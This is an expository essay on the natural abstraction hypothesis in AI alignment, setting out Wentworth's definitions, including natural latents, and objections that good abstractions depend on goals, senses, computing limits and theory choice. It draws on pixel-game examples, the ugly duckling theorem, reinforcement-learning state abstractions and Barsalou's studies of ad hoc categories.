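# Objections that good abstractions depend on goals, questions, senses and computing limits

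## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims and what its critics deny

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world allows concepts that briefly summarize large systems, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed it over several years, partly because people would find it much easier to understand and direct an artificial mind whose concepts matched their own. His critics mostly accept that good summaries exist, but they deny that the world alone determines which ones are good. They think this also depends on the goals, senses, computing limits and existing theories of whoever uses the summary.

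In this debate, an abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of the detail and keeps what is needed to predict something. Two examples from Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* recur throughout the literature. A street map of New York leaves out street widths, potholes, water mains and building fronts, but a visitor can still use it to tell whether the Metropolitan Museum is within a mile of the Hudson. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but a physicist can predict the pressure very precisely from just the temperature, number of particles and volume.

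### A summary for a chosen set of questions

Wentworth's first definition starts from a detailed model of the system and a set of queries, which are questions about the system that the abstraction must be enough to answer. For the gas, one query might be whether the pressure is 12 torr, the volume is one cubic metre and the temperature is 110 kelvin. The abstraction keeps all the information relevant to the queries and discards the rest. If M is the detailed model and Q the set of queries, the probabilities P[q | M] for all q in Q contain all the relevant information.

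Two ideas from information theory and statistics make "exactly the information relevant" precise. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(X) − H(X | Y), where H measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip and an accurate record of it share one bit, but only about half a bit if the record is wrong one time in ten. A sufficient statistic is a function f of the data X that keeps all the information in X about a chosen target Y, so that P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]. For someone estimating the bias of a coin from a thousand flips, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the flips adds nothing. Sufficiency depends on the target, so the number of heads is not sufficient for someone who wants to know how the last flip landed.

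The definition by queries has the same feature, and Wentworth saw the problem immediately. He had described the class of queries for a street map as everything one can deduce from a street map. By that definition, he conceded, "anything can be an 'abstract map' of any 'concrete territory'". For example, a list of the houses whose numbers have digits that add up to seven is a perfect summary of Manhattan for anyone who only wants to know which houses those are. The definition doesn't rank a traveller's questions above that one, so the ranking has to come from somewhere else, and the critics' natural suggestion is that it comes from the person asking.

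Wentworth noted that some large sets of queries all require roughly the same information. For example, nearly any question about how a gas will behave in bulk, now or later, depends on the same few starting quantities. He called such cases natural abstractions and described them as "a property of the territory", meaning the system itself, because the detailed model of the system determines which large classes of questions need only a little information.

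A commenter under the post tested this with a deliberately silly goal. Suppose two friends want to maximise the number of DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a number that a fixed scrambling procedure computes from the string) is prime, and they call such strings "ana". The concept is useful to them, and it would also be useful to a detective whose only information about a culprit's DNA was that it was ana. Someone replied that this was true, but that writing DNA as a string of four letters serves a very wide variety of goals, while the hash serves few. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes naturalness depend on a count of goals or questions, and somebody has to decide how to count them, because for every ordinary question one can invent a scrambled one.

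### Definitions without a list of questions

In his later definitions, Wentworth tries to do without the list. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* he divides a system into variables, some near the part under study and the rest far away, and requires the summary to keep all the information relevant to the far ones. In symbols, P[far | near] = P[far | f(near)], where f(near) is the summary, so the summary is a sufficient statistic of the near part for predicting everything far away. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat another star as a point, because only the star's total mass and the location of its centre of mass make a difference at that distance. Somebody who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages on the processor, because beyond a few microns noise has wiped out all information about them except the numbers they encode.

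This removes the list of questions, but some choices remain. Wentworth allows that what counts as "nearby" may vary by application. It could be a region of space, a stretch of time, or a set of neighbours in a causal graph. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that analysts who work outwards in different directions may get different abstractions. The choice of direction then partly determines the abstraction, as the choice of queries did before.

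His remedy, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, was to look for redundant information, meaning information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. The speed of a spinning gear is redundant because you can estimate it from any patch of a hundred atoms or so. The velocity of one atom is not, because distant patches contain no information about it.

To make this exact, Wentworth proposed repeatedly picking a variable at random, discarding its value, and drawing a new one from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. Any information that survives many repetitions must have been stored in more than one place. The amount of redundant information is I(X⁰; X^∞), the mutual information between the starting values and the values after a very long run.

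In the example of the coin and its written record, the procedure can restore either one from the other after it is erased, so the one shared bit lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each round carries roughly a 20% chance of losing the original value, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it remains. Exact conservation is thus a very strict standard, and in practice Wentworth is interested in information that disappears slowly. For instance, the average of many separate measurements of one stick drifts so little per round that it is almost conserved.

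He sketched an argument that, conditional on the redundant information, far-apart parts of a system are independent in whichever direction one works outwards, which would settle the matter of the two antennas. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the programme at length in *Natural Abstractions*, which they checked with Wentworth. They formally proved one of the programme's earlier theorems but were not sure that this link between distance and redundancy can be proven.

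The most developed version is the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without its being among them, such as the unknown bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over the observable parts X₁, …, Xₙ when it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent of one another, so P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ].
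- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to determine Λ, so H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. In the approximate version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) only has to stay below some small error ε.

Either condition can hold without the other. The bias of a die mediates between the rolls, but a single roll reveals very little about the bias. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph can be read from any small patch of the frame, but the patches may still be correlated through shared lighting once the colour is known. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Every sizeable chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent. The die's bias is also an approximate natural latent over batches of 500 rolls, because two such batches give about the same estimate of it.

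Wentworth and Lorell care about these two conditions because two models can make the same testable predictions and yet have radically different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and who each have a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. This is because a natural latent can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so it is information that X₁ and X₂ share. All such information has to pass through any mediator, so every mediator determines the natural latent.

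The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation only if her variable can be recovered from either one, which is the redundancy condition. Small errors have a limited effect. In a worked example, a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of a thousand. The theorem implies that, given the bias, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about which side came up more often in a batch.

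This result about different minds is the strongest the programme has, but it holds only if the two agents already make the same predictions about the same observables, agree on how to divide those observables into parts, and have latents that fully explain how the parts are related. Some systems also have no natural latent. Much of the critics' case amounts to doubting that two very different minds would meet those conditions.

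### The separate claims inside the hypothesis

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information about it that is relevant far away from it. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries.

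Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the hypothesis into more specific claims, which makes it easier to locate a disagreement. They separate the question of whether minds converge, which they call universality, from the question of whether redundant information is the right mathematical description of what minds converge on. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. They also distinguish several claims within universality.

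One claim of the hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same set of abstractions. Different minds looking at a gear may track its angle, speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal jiggling of one particular atom. Because minds can learn different subsets, the claim leaves room for goals. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth granted that an alien who observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, and he compared indifference to a lack of data. On his account, values help determine which concepts a mind takes from the set but don't affect what the set contains.

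A further claim is that the set is roughly discrete. A system could in principle track a blend of the gear's speed ω and temperature T, say aω + bT, and varying a and b would give a continuous family of slightly different concepts. According to the hypothesis, minds do not use such blends, and speed and temperature are separate items in the set. Without this claim the previous one is weak, since two minds could draw on the same information and still have no concept in common. This claim is one of the main points in dispute.

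The hypothesis also claims that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick the concept up from a few examples. If the same holds for every natural abstraction and every general mind, an artificial mind's concepts might be unfamiliar to people, but people could still learn them, except those too large for a human head. Chan, Lang and Jenner also claim that both humans and machine-learning models are minds of this kind. They mention an earlier critic, Charlie Steiner, who speculated that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful, or that AI systems may not learn enough of them.

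The mathematics gives these claims limited support. As of 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem that implied any form of universality and none that showed discreteness. The definitions pick out all the redundant information in a system together, without dividing it into separate concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem has since come closer, but they assume that minds agree in their predictions and offer only an informal argument for why minds would converge on natural latents. It is also unsettled which minds the hypothesis covers. Wentworth told Filan that the mathematics did not yet address the question, and that good performance alone would not force a mind to use natural abstractions, since a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally. He expects the additional pressure towards natural abstractions to come from a need for strategies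 that keep working when the data change a little.

One commenter on the project distinguished two hypotheses. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that small summaries work for broad classes of predictions. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" adds that there is one natural set of these summaries for any given phenomenon. Many critics accept the first but doubt the second. The commenter cited competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness.

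### The territory-first position

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, bases his current view on the example of a gas. Molecules in a box collide, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. The uncertainty grows exponentially, and after a short time the best possible predictions about the molecules' motion use only the quantities that collisions cannot change, which are the total energy, the number of particles and the size of the box. This holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence with an entirely different kind of mind. Wentworth calls the fact that these few numbers summarise all the usable information "a property of the physical gas".

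The argument makes one assumption about the observer, that it is somewhat uncertain about the starting positions and velocities. Wentworth thinks this is true of any observer of a real physical system, and that is hard to dispute. Within its scope the argument looks sound. But it concerns what any observer *could* predict about the gas once time has passed. It doesn't show that a given mind will care about the gas, have an instrument that responds to its energy, or describe the same facts with the same variables.

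He lists much unfinished work, even on the physical side. Natural latents identify which information has to pass between the parts of a system, but they give much less information about how to represent it or which laws relate the high-level quantities to one another. He writes that the study of how trained minds come to store the structure of their environment is much more wide open. One reader objected that concepts that depend on a particular mind's architecture, such as "love" and "humor", are an exception to the approach. A gas is about the easiest case for the hypothesis, so it is fair to ask how far conclusions about gases extend to such concepts.

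### Four things an abstraction might be relative to

The critics' objections are often lumped together as "observer-dependence". Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* separates several of them by varying one feature of the mind while holding everything else fixed. With some additions from Chan, Lang and Jenner, the objections fall into four kinds.

An abstraction might depend on goals and queries. Harwood imagines two programs playing a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white squares. Both can see the whole grid and flip squares, and both must be short, so neither can list what to do in every situation. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other earns them for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Harwood expects the first to develop a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "rim", and neither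 to have any use for the other's. He did not run the experiment, though a different result is hard to imagine.

The abstractions a learner forms might depend on its senses. If two otherwise identical learners have different cameras, one colour and one black-and-white, only the first will form the concept "blue". Harwood doubts that defenders of the hypothesis would count this against it, and Wentworth's reply to him supports that doubt. Wentworth said that minds with different senses can still converge on the same abstractions, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew.

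Which abstractions are good might depend on how much computing power is available. Chan, Lang and Jenner point to one-way permutations, which scramble a message in a way that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message and the original have the highest possible mutual information, yet someone who has only the scrambled message has learned nothing usable. Every definition given above treats the two as equivalent. When a reader of *What is Abstraction?* raised a similar case, Wentworth answered that he had generally assumed unlimited computing power. He expected a version of probability theory for limited reasoners to give a qualitatively similar notion of abstraction.

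Finally, an abstraction might be relative to the choice of theory, meaning the variables a mind uses to describe the facts. If two particles on a line are known to be on the same side of some point, their positions carry redundant information, since either one reveals which side both are on. Physicists also describe such particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the redundancy is gone in this description.

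A critic may hold any one of these objections without the others. Harwood's two programs differ only in their goals. Two code-breakers may want the same message and have the same intercepted text, while only one has a machine fast enough to decrypt it. Two physicists with the same aims, instruments and computers may still prefer different variables. So an answer to one objection need not answer the rest. The translation theorem addresses Quine's worry about rival theories, but only for agents who already agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe. It gives no reason to think that a mind with strange goals, or without eyes, would make those predictions at all.

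## The case that goals and questions decide which summary is good

The objection from goals depends on an example of two agents that see the same world in the same way, have the same resources, and still have good reason to summarise it differently. The pixel game in *Abstractions are not Natural* is such an example.

### Two scoring rules for one board

In the full version of the game, a program moves a cursor one square at a time over the six-by-six board and can flip the square under it. After a million steps, the program receives a score, the board resets to a random pattern, and the next round begins. System A scores one point for each square that matches a pattern with a black top half and a white bottom half. System B scores one point for each square that matches a pattern with a white rim and a black middle.

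Both systems abstract only because long programs are penalized. Without that penalty, each could hold separate instructions for all 36 squares. The scoring rule determines which abstraction each system ends up with.

| Part of the board | Squares | Colour that scores for A | Colour that scores for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top half, inner | 8 | black | black |
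| Bottom half, rim | 10 | white | white |
| Bottom half, inner | 8 | white | black |

Knowing whether a square is in the top or bottom half doesn't help you guess whether it lies on the rim. A square picked at random has a 20 in 36 chance of being on the rim, and the chance is the same, 10 in 18, in each half. The mutual information between "which half" and "rim or middle" is therefore exactly zero, and someone who knows the half still has all of the original 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the rim.

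Neither agent's concept helps the other score more points. If A has to colour the board using only B's concept, with one colour for the rim and one for the middle, it gets 10 points from the rim and 8 from the middle whichever colours it picks. A random board also scores 18 on average. If B has to work with halves, the best it can do is paint everything white for 20 points, and it doesn't need the concept of a half to do that.

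The board also gives no reason to prefer either concept. If the starting colours are independent, no square carries information about any other, so there is no redundant information for Wentworth's later definitions to pick out. Someone could reward any of 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) target patterns. Requiring short programs rules out most of them, but it leaves stripes, checkerboards, quarters and diagonals as well as halves and rims.

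A defender can fairly answer that the physical world is not much like a board of random squares, because parts of real things carry information about one another. The hypothesis rests on this. The gas, Wentworth's favourite example, is therefore a better test of the objection.

### One particle in a gas

Another critic put that test to Wentworth in conversation. Pressure sorts the detailed arrangements of a gas's molecules into classes, one for each pressure. This is a macrostate partition, which groups detailed states that an observer treats as the same. An observer who cares only about where one chosen molecule is would sort the arrangements by that molecule's position instead. The molecules are interchangeable, so knowing the pressure gives this observer essentially no information about where the chosen one is. On this argument, people find pressure useful because they are large objects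 that deal with gases in bulk.

Wentworth answered that pressure would still be a natural summary for the observer with the odd interest. Suppose she wants to predict where the molecule will be some time from now. Because of the collisions, her present measurements soon help only through a few bulk quantities:

P[later state | measurements now] = P[later state | pressure, volume, temperature].

The molecule's position is part of the later state, so the equation covers it too. He added that observers don't really choose which partition to track. Their instruments fix what they can tell apart, and they can only choose to throw away more information.

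This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every partition is equally available, because it shows that wanting to know something does not make it predictable. But the observer does not need all three numbers. Her best prediction is that the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and this stays the same if the temperature doubles. Pressure, volume and temperature are together a sufficient statistic for her question, but so are the dimensions of the box on their own. The smallest summary that answers her question therefore leaves out pressure and temperature.

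Wentworth himself raised a more extreme case. The box is cut into 1,024 thin, numbered slices, and the question is whether the molecule will be in an odd or an even one. The answer is roughly the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position. No summary allows a better prediction than a coin toss, so the best summary for this question is an empty one.

The critic then restated the position, and Wentworth agreed with the restatement. A natural abstraction is a summary of whatever an observer's senses allow it to distinguish, so it depends on the observer. If one instead defines it as a summary for a particular variable, it also depends on that variable, and therefore on goals.

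He can avoid the dependence on goals by always using the broader definition, which requires the summary to preserve everything predictable. This is easy for a gas, because everything predictable about it fits into three numbers. It would be much harder for a forest or a city, where an observer could predict millions of separate things and no finite mind keeps track of them all. Defenders say that in such cases a mind's values only affect which items it picks from a fixed list, but then that choice accounts for most of what any actual mind's summary contains. This is easy to miss in the gas example because so little about a gas is predictable.

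### Similarity without weights

A general result supports the critics' suspicion that the world alone does not determine which summaries are better. Satosi Watanabe published it in 1969 and named it the ugly duckling theorem, after the Andersen story.

Suppose we have two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. A predicate is a property that is true or false of each bird. We count predicates that are true of exactly the same birds as one, so each predicate amounts to a set of birds. With three birds there are eight: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. We can measure how similar two birds are by counting the predicates true of both. The swans share two, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Swan A and the duckling also share two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}.

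The same thing happens with any number of objects. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, shows that any pair among n objects shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in the set or out of it. With ten objects, there are 1,024 predicates, and every pair shares 256 of them. If all predicates count equally, every pair of objects is equally similar.

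The theorem applies only when every predicate has equal weight. Most people will reasonably object that "is a swan" is a real property and "is either swan A or the duckling" is a contrivance, but that objection gives the first predicate more weight. Psychologists who study categories have a similar example without the mathematics. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and less than 10,001, and neither existed ten million years ago. You can extend this list of shared properties indefinitely, and the two remain dissimilar only because nobody cares about the properties on it.

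Watanabe's theorem proves that some weighting is necessary, but it doesn't prove that goals must supply the weights, though critics sometimes write as if it did. Imafuku derives a weighting from description length. Each predicate receives the weight e^(−β|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of a program that picks out the set and β sets how strongly length reduces the weight. At β = 0 every predicate has the same weight and Watanabe's result holds. At β = ln 2 each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose, for illustration, that "bird" takes 2 bits, "swan" takes 3 and "swan A or the duckling" takes 10. Then the predicates shared by the two swans have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375, while those shared by swan A and the duckling have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/1024, or about 0.251. The two swans are therefore more similar to each other than swan A is to the duckling, and goals played no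 part in the weighting, except perhaps in the choice of programming language.

Wentworth's definitions contain a different weighting, based on probabilities. In one of his examples, the typical genome of a tree species is approximately a natural latent over the individual trees, and any moderately large sample of the trees reveals it. Knowing a tree's species therefore lets you predict a huge number of other facts about it, while knowing that it belongs to an arbitrary set of trees lets you predict almost none. The ugly duckling theorem doesn't refute this argument, because it counts predicates and ignores how well one predicts another.

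### Counting the goals that a summary serves

The "ana" strings from the discussion under *What is Abstraction?* help to test these two weightings. They are the DNA strings whose MD5 hash is a prime number. A program that computes the hash and checks whether the result is prime is fairly short, and much shorter than a description of an oak tree. The concept therefore does well on description length but badly on prediction, because you learn nothing else about an organism from knowing that its DNA string is ana.

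Wentworth replied that the four-letter sequence serves far more goals than the hash, and gave a reason to expect such differences. The shortest complete description of a thing doesn't depend on anybody's goals, and people who want only part of the information can often reuse the methods that make the complete description short. For example, Huffman coding compresses a text by giving common characters short codes. Someone who keeps only part of the text can use the same codes, as long as that part has roughly the same mix of characters.

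That argument shows that people with different goals may share a code, but not that they will keep the same content. If one reader of a diary copies every line about money and another copies every line about the weather, they can both use the same Huffman codes and still have no line in common.

The larger difficulty is deciding what "far more goals" means. If all possible questions count equally, no summary serves more of them than any other summary of the same size. For example, a summary that sorts the 36 squares of the pixel board into two groups fully settles exactly four of the 2³⁶ possible yes-or-no questions about where a square is: whether it is in the first group, whether it is in the second, and two empty questions, one always answered yes and the other always no. This is true whether the summary picks out the top half, the rim, or a group of squares chosen at random. A summary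 with k groups settles 2ᵏ questions, whichever groups they are. The critic who raised the gas example made the same objection to defining a natural partition as one that is useful for many others.

In that discussion, a defender offered the "centre point of America", the point with half the population on either side of it, as an obviously bad abstraction. The defender suggested that good abstractions track parts of the world that have a surprising amount of influence on other parts. The critic thought this was circular, since influence on other parts matters only to someone who already cares about those parts. That objection seems too quick, because a thing can have many physical effects whether or not anyone cares about them. But one still has to decide which effects to count as separate and how much they differ.

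So the reply about breadth needs a weighting over goals, and the natural one is how common each goal is among the minds that exist or are likely to exist. With that weighting, Wentworth's claim about DNA is surely correct, but it is then partly a claim about minds and would change if those minds had different goals.

Two goals can also share an accurate summary that serves neither very well. Two readers of Wentworth's work argued over an example of this. A system can be in any of six states, and an objective rule groups a, b and c together as x, and d, e and f together as y. One agent prefers a to b and b to c, the other has the reverse order, and both think d, e and f are far worse. Both therefore prefer x to y, and one reader concluded that the agents could agree at the level of x and y. The other reader imagined that the agents were a human and a flatworm, and that c was the flatworm's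 ideal world. A human would not be content with c merely because it counts as x. The grouping is correct and both agents can use it, but it leaves out the differences among a, b and c, which are what they would fight about.

### How reward shapes an abstraction

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives, have worked out in detail how a summary can depend on a goal. They describe the world as a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to another state with some probability. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Qπ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Q* is the same quantity for the best policy. A state abstraction is a function that sorts the states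 into groups, so that the agent can treat each group as one state.

A doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes an agent in a wide hallway that has to reach the exit at the far end. If the hallway is N squares wide and M squares long, there are N × M positions, but the agent can ignore its distance from the side walls and distinguish only M positions along the hall. If the reward is at the left-hand wall instead, the agent should keep track of its sideways position and ignore its progress down the hall. The hallway, the agent's senses and its computing power are the same in both cases.

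Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman put five kinds of state abstraction in order in 2006. The dissertation restates their definitions, according to which two states may go in the same group only if:

- Model: every action brings the same reward in both states and has the same chance of leading into each group.
- Qπ: every action has the same value in both states under every policy.
- Q*: every action has the same value in both states under the best policy.
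- a*: the best action is the same in both states and has the same value.
- π*: the best action is the same in both states.

They proved that any grouping that meets one of these conditions also meets all the conditions below it, so conditions further down the list allow coarser groupings. They also depend less on how the world works and more on reward. An agent that groups nothing has the same description of the world whatever its goal. Under the model condition, it keeps a description of how the world moves from group to group, which it can reuse for a new goal as long as the new reward doesn't differ within a group. The Qπ condition depends only on the value of actions, so where they lead matters only through the reward. The Q* condition leaves out anything that matters only under a worse policy. The a* condition also leaves out how bad the inferior actions are, and π* leaves out how good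 the best one is.

Even the model condition depends on the reward more than it appears to. If every action in every state brings the same reward, a single group containing every state meets the condition, because every action leads into that group with probability 1. The coarsest grouping that meets the condition separates states only when their rewards differ or when separating them is necessary to predict those differences.

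Walsh, Li and Littman give a small example in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world of the kind just described. Each state in the example has a position, given by X and Y, and two extra variables, Color and Counter, which take d values each. One action raises Counter by one and always carries a penalty of 1. Another raises Color by one and carries a penalty of 1 plus the current value of Color. The Q* grouping drops Counter, since no action's value depends on it, but has to keep Color, because Color affects the penalty for an action that the agent should never take. The a* grouping drops Color as well, and the π* grouping keeps only X. If d is 10, each position has 100 combinations of the extra variables, which the Q* grouping reduces to 10 and the a* grouping to one.

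The last step merges too much. The best action depends only on X, but standard planning methods that use X alone arrive at a worse policy. These methods need to compare the values of different routes, and the grouping has merged squares where those values differ. Li, Walsh and Littman proved that planning with any of the first four kinds of abstraction gives a policy that is optimal in the full world, and that planning with π* may not. This counts a little against the objection from goals. An agent that keeps only the information its goal strictly requires may not be able to work out how to reach that goal, so learners have some reason to keep more. But the a* grouping avoids the problem, and it is still tied to one reward.

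Ignoring the goal when choosing an abstraction can also lead to serious errors. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies agents that choose among candidate abstractions by how well each one predicts some target. (Active inference is a theory in which a single objective governs both how an agent represents the world and how it acts.) In one version, each candidate is scored on how well it predicts its own labels. A coarse candidate that merges two states with different best actions can then score higher than the true abstraction under every policy, and the agent will not discover the error through anything it experiences while acting on the coarse candidate.

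Scoring candidate abstractions by how well they predict their own labels can favour a useless one. Suppose an agent keeps landing at random in one of two rooms, and it should turn left in one and right in the other. A candidate that merges the rooms has one label, which it predicts with certainty every time. A candidate that separates them gives each label a probability of one half, so after twenty visits it has assigned a probability of about one in a million to the sequence of labels that occurred. The merged candidate scores far better, but an agent using it can't know which way to turn. If the agent instead scores candidates by how well they predict the value of its actions, its total loss compared with the best policy grows only about as fast as the square root of time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true abstraction is among the candidates.

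Under Wentworth's definitions, the quality of a summary depends on how well it predicts other parts of the world, not itself. But if the two rooms differ only in which turn brings the reward, those definitions distinguish the rooms only if the reward is one of the variables the summary has to predict.

### When both players share a board

One commenter answered Harwood by asking what counts as nature in the pixel game. If nature is only the board, "top half", "rim" and the other categories are not natural abstractions, because they exist only in the scoring rules. If nature includes the player, or at least its scoring rule, the halves are natural when A plays and the rim is natural when B plays. The commenter then argued that if both systems are on the same board, all the categories become natural for both.

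A and B disagree about 18 of the 36 squares: the ten rim squares in the top half and the eight inner squares in the bottom half. A paints the top half black and finds ten of its squares white again. It cannot predict which ten will change using only the concept of a half, but it can predict all of them if it also has the concept of a rim. So A has a reason to learn B's concept, if it is a capable enough learner, even though that concept plays no part in A's own score.

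This argument answers Harwood's claim that two systems need similar goals to form similar abstractions, but abstractions still depend a good deal on goals. A learns about the rim because B has a goal that involves it, and without B, A would have no reason to. Of the billions of patterns that someone could reward, only those that some player on the board is actually pursuing become worth learning.

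Harwood had anticipated a similar point with honeybees, which dance to tell one another that there are flowers about 40 metres away. Defenders can point out that people have learned this concept from a very different animal. Harwood replied that people did so only because some of them wanted to understand bees, and that it took years. The commenter with the shared board agreed that "the dance for nearby flowers" is natural for anyone trying to understand bees, and that this is a trivial sense of "natural".

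It also matters who is learning from whom. When A watches B, B's moves are visible and its target is simple. If the other player's goal is unknown and complicated, the observer has to work out both the goal and the concepts at once, which can be much harder than noticing a regularity in nature. Another reader worried that, for this reason, people may not be able to understand the concepts of an AI system whose final goals differ from theirs.

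### The charge of triviality

Harwood's last complaint is that defenders can answer examples like these by adding conditions to the hypothesis. If two systems with different cameras have different concepts, a defender can attribute the difference to the cameras. If one of them has never come across a laptop, the defender can point to its environment. If a tarantula has no concept of Bulgaria, the defender can point to its brain. After the pixel game, the defender can add similar goals as a condition. The hypothesis then predicts that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions provided that they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this is dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that minds identical in every respect will have the same concepts. He was also frustrated that people kept agreeing with his counterexamples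 without treating them as evidence against anything.

In his reply, Wentworth kept the condition about environments but rejected the one about goals. He said that finding that systems with different goals failed to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. This commitment protects his version from the charge as Harwood stated it. In place of the goal condition, he required that a system's goals call for fairly general-purpose capabilities and that the system achieve those goals. A program that colours squares has no such capabilities, so the pixel game is not a counterexample.

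Whether agents with many goals do converge is an empirical question, but Wentworth's description of the condition could make the hypothesis trivial for a new reason. He wrote that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If that is part of what "general" means, then general minds share the natural abstractions by definition. To avoid this, defenders need a test of generality that doesn't mention abstractions, such as success on a broad range of tasks. They then have to show that minds that pass it use the same concepts. Wentworth expects this because a mind without natural abstractions would need something like a simulation of every particle, or enormous amounts of data, to predict the world correctly.

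Harwood suggested some ways to give the hypothesis content again. One is to claim only that some abstractions survive every change of senses, constraints and goals. He asks for an example of such an abstraction, and offers to design a mind that lacks it. Commenters proposed the counting numbers, "bigger" and "smaller", "food" and "atom". He could still design a mind that lacks any of these concepts, since a simple enough mind can lack any concept, but the examples make his offer look less impressive because those minds would have to be very limited.

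A colleague of Harwood's suggested another idea, that small changes in goals may produce only small changes in concepts, and that it may take exponentially different goals to produce very different concepts. This would need a way to measure distances between goals and between sets of concepts, and Harwood knew of no work that had supplied one. The pixel game is hard to reconcile with the idea, because the scoring rules of A and B are about equally simple by any ordinary measure, yet their concepts share no information.

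His most ambitious suggestion is a theorem that an agent cannot do better than chance at its goals unless those goals can be stated in terms of the natural abstractions. Strange goals would still be possible, but agents with them would fail. Any such theorem would have to exclude worlds like the pixel board, where B can collect all 36 points by using a concept that nothing on the board singles out.

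## Human categories that are built to serve a goal

Researchers made up the two programs on the pixel board and the agent in the hallway to show that a goal can determine a summary. People also sort things by purpose, and psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s. Their experiments bear on whether a goal can give someone a new concept or only draws attention to concepts most people already have.

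### Categories made for one occasion

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) used the title term for groupings that most people rarely or never think of and that cut across the correlational structure of the environment, meaning the way some properties tend to occur together. The category "bird" follows that structure, because something with feathers probably flies and builds nests and probably has no gills. Things to take when escaping a burning house, such as the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket, have little in common except that they are worth saving. The dog is much more like the mammals outside the category than like the stereo.

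By Wentworth's definitions, "bird" is a good candidate for a natural abstraction and "things to take from a fire" is a poor one, because knowing one member of the second category lets you infer almost nothing about the others. People still have good reason to form that category.

Ordinary categories have graded membership. A chair is a better example of furniture than a bookcase is, and people aren't sure whether a radio counts. Barsalou tested whether ad hoc categories work the same way by giving twelve students eight short stories about people with goals. In one story, the Mafia wants to kill Roy, who lives in Las Vegas. The students circled which of six options belonged to the category "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and ranked all six from best example to worst. Barsalou included moving to the mountains of Mexico as a clear member, staying in Las Vegas as a clear non-member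 and moving to Reno as a doubtful case.

Agreement between the students' rankings averaged 0.87 across the eight categories, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Some of that comes from telling members from non-members, but agreement was still 0.54 for the members alone. As with ordinary categories, students often disagreed about whether doubtful cases belonged.

In a second study, students judged how typical six members were of their category, for nine ordinary categories, such as fruit and vehicles, and nine ad hoc ones. Twelve students rated the members and another twelve ranked them. The average agreement between ratings was 0.50 for the ordinary categories and 0.56 for the ad hoc ones. For rankings it was 0.57 and 0.54. Neither difference was statistically significant, so people agree about as much on how typical members are in categories they have hardly ever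 thought about as in familiar ones.

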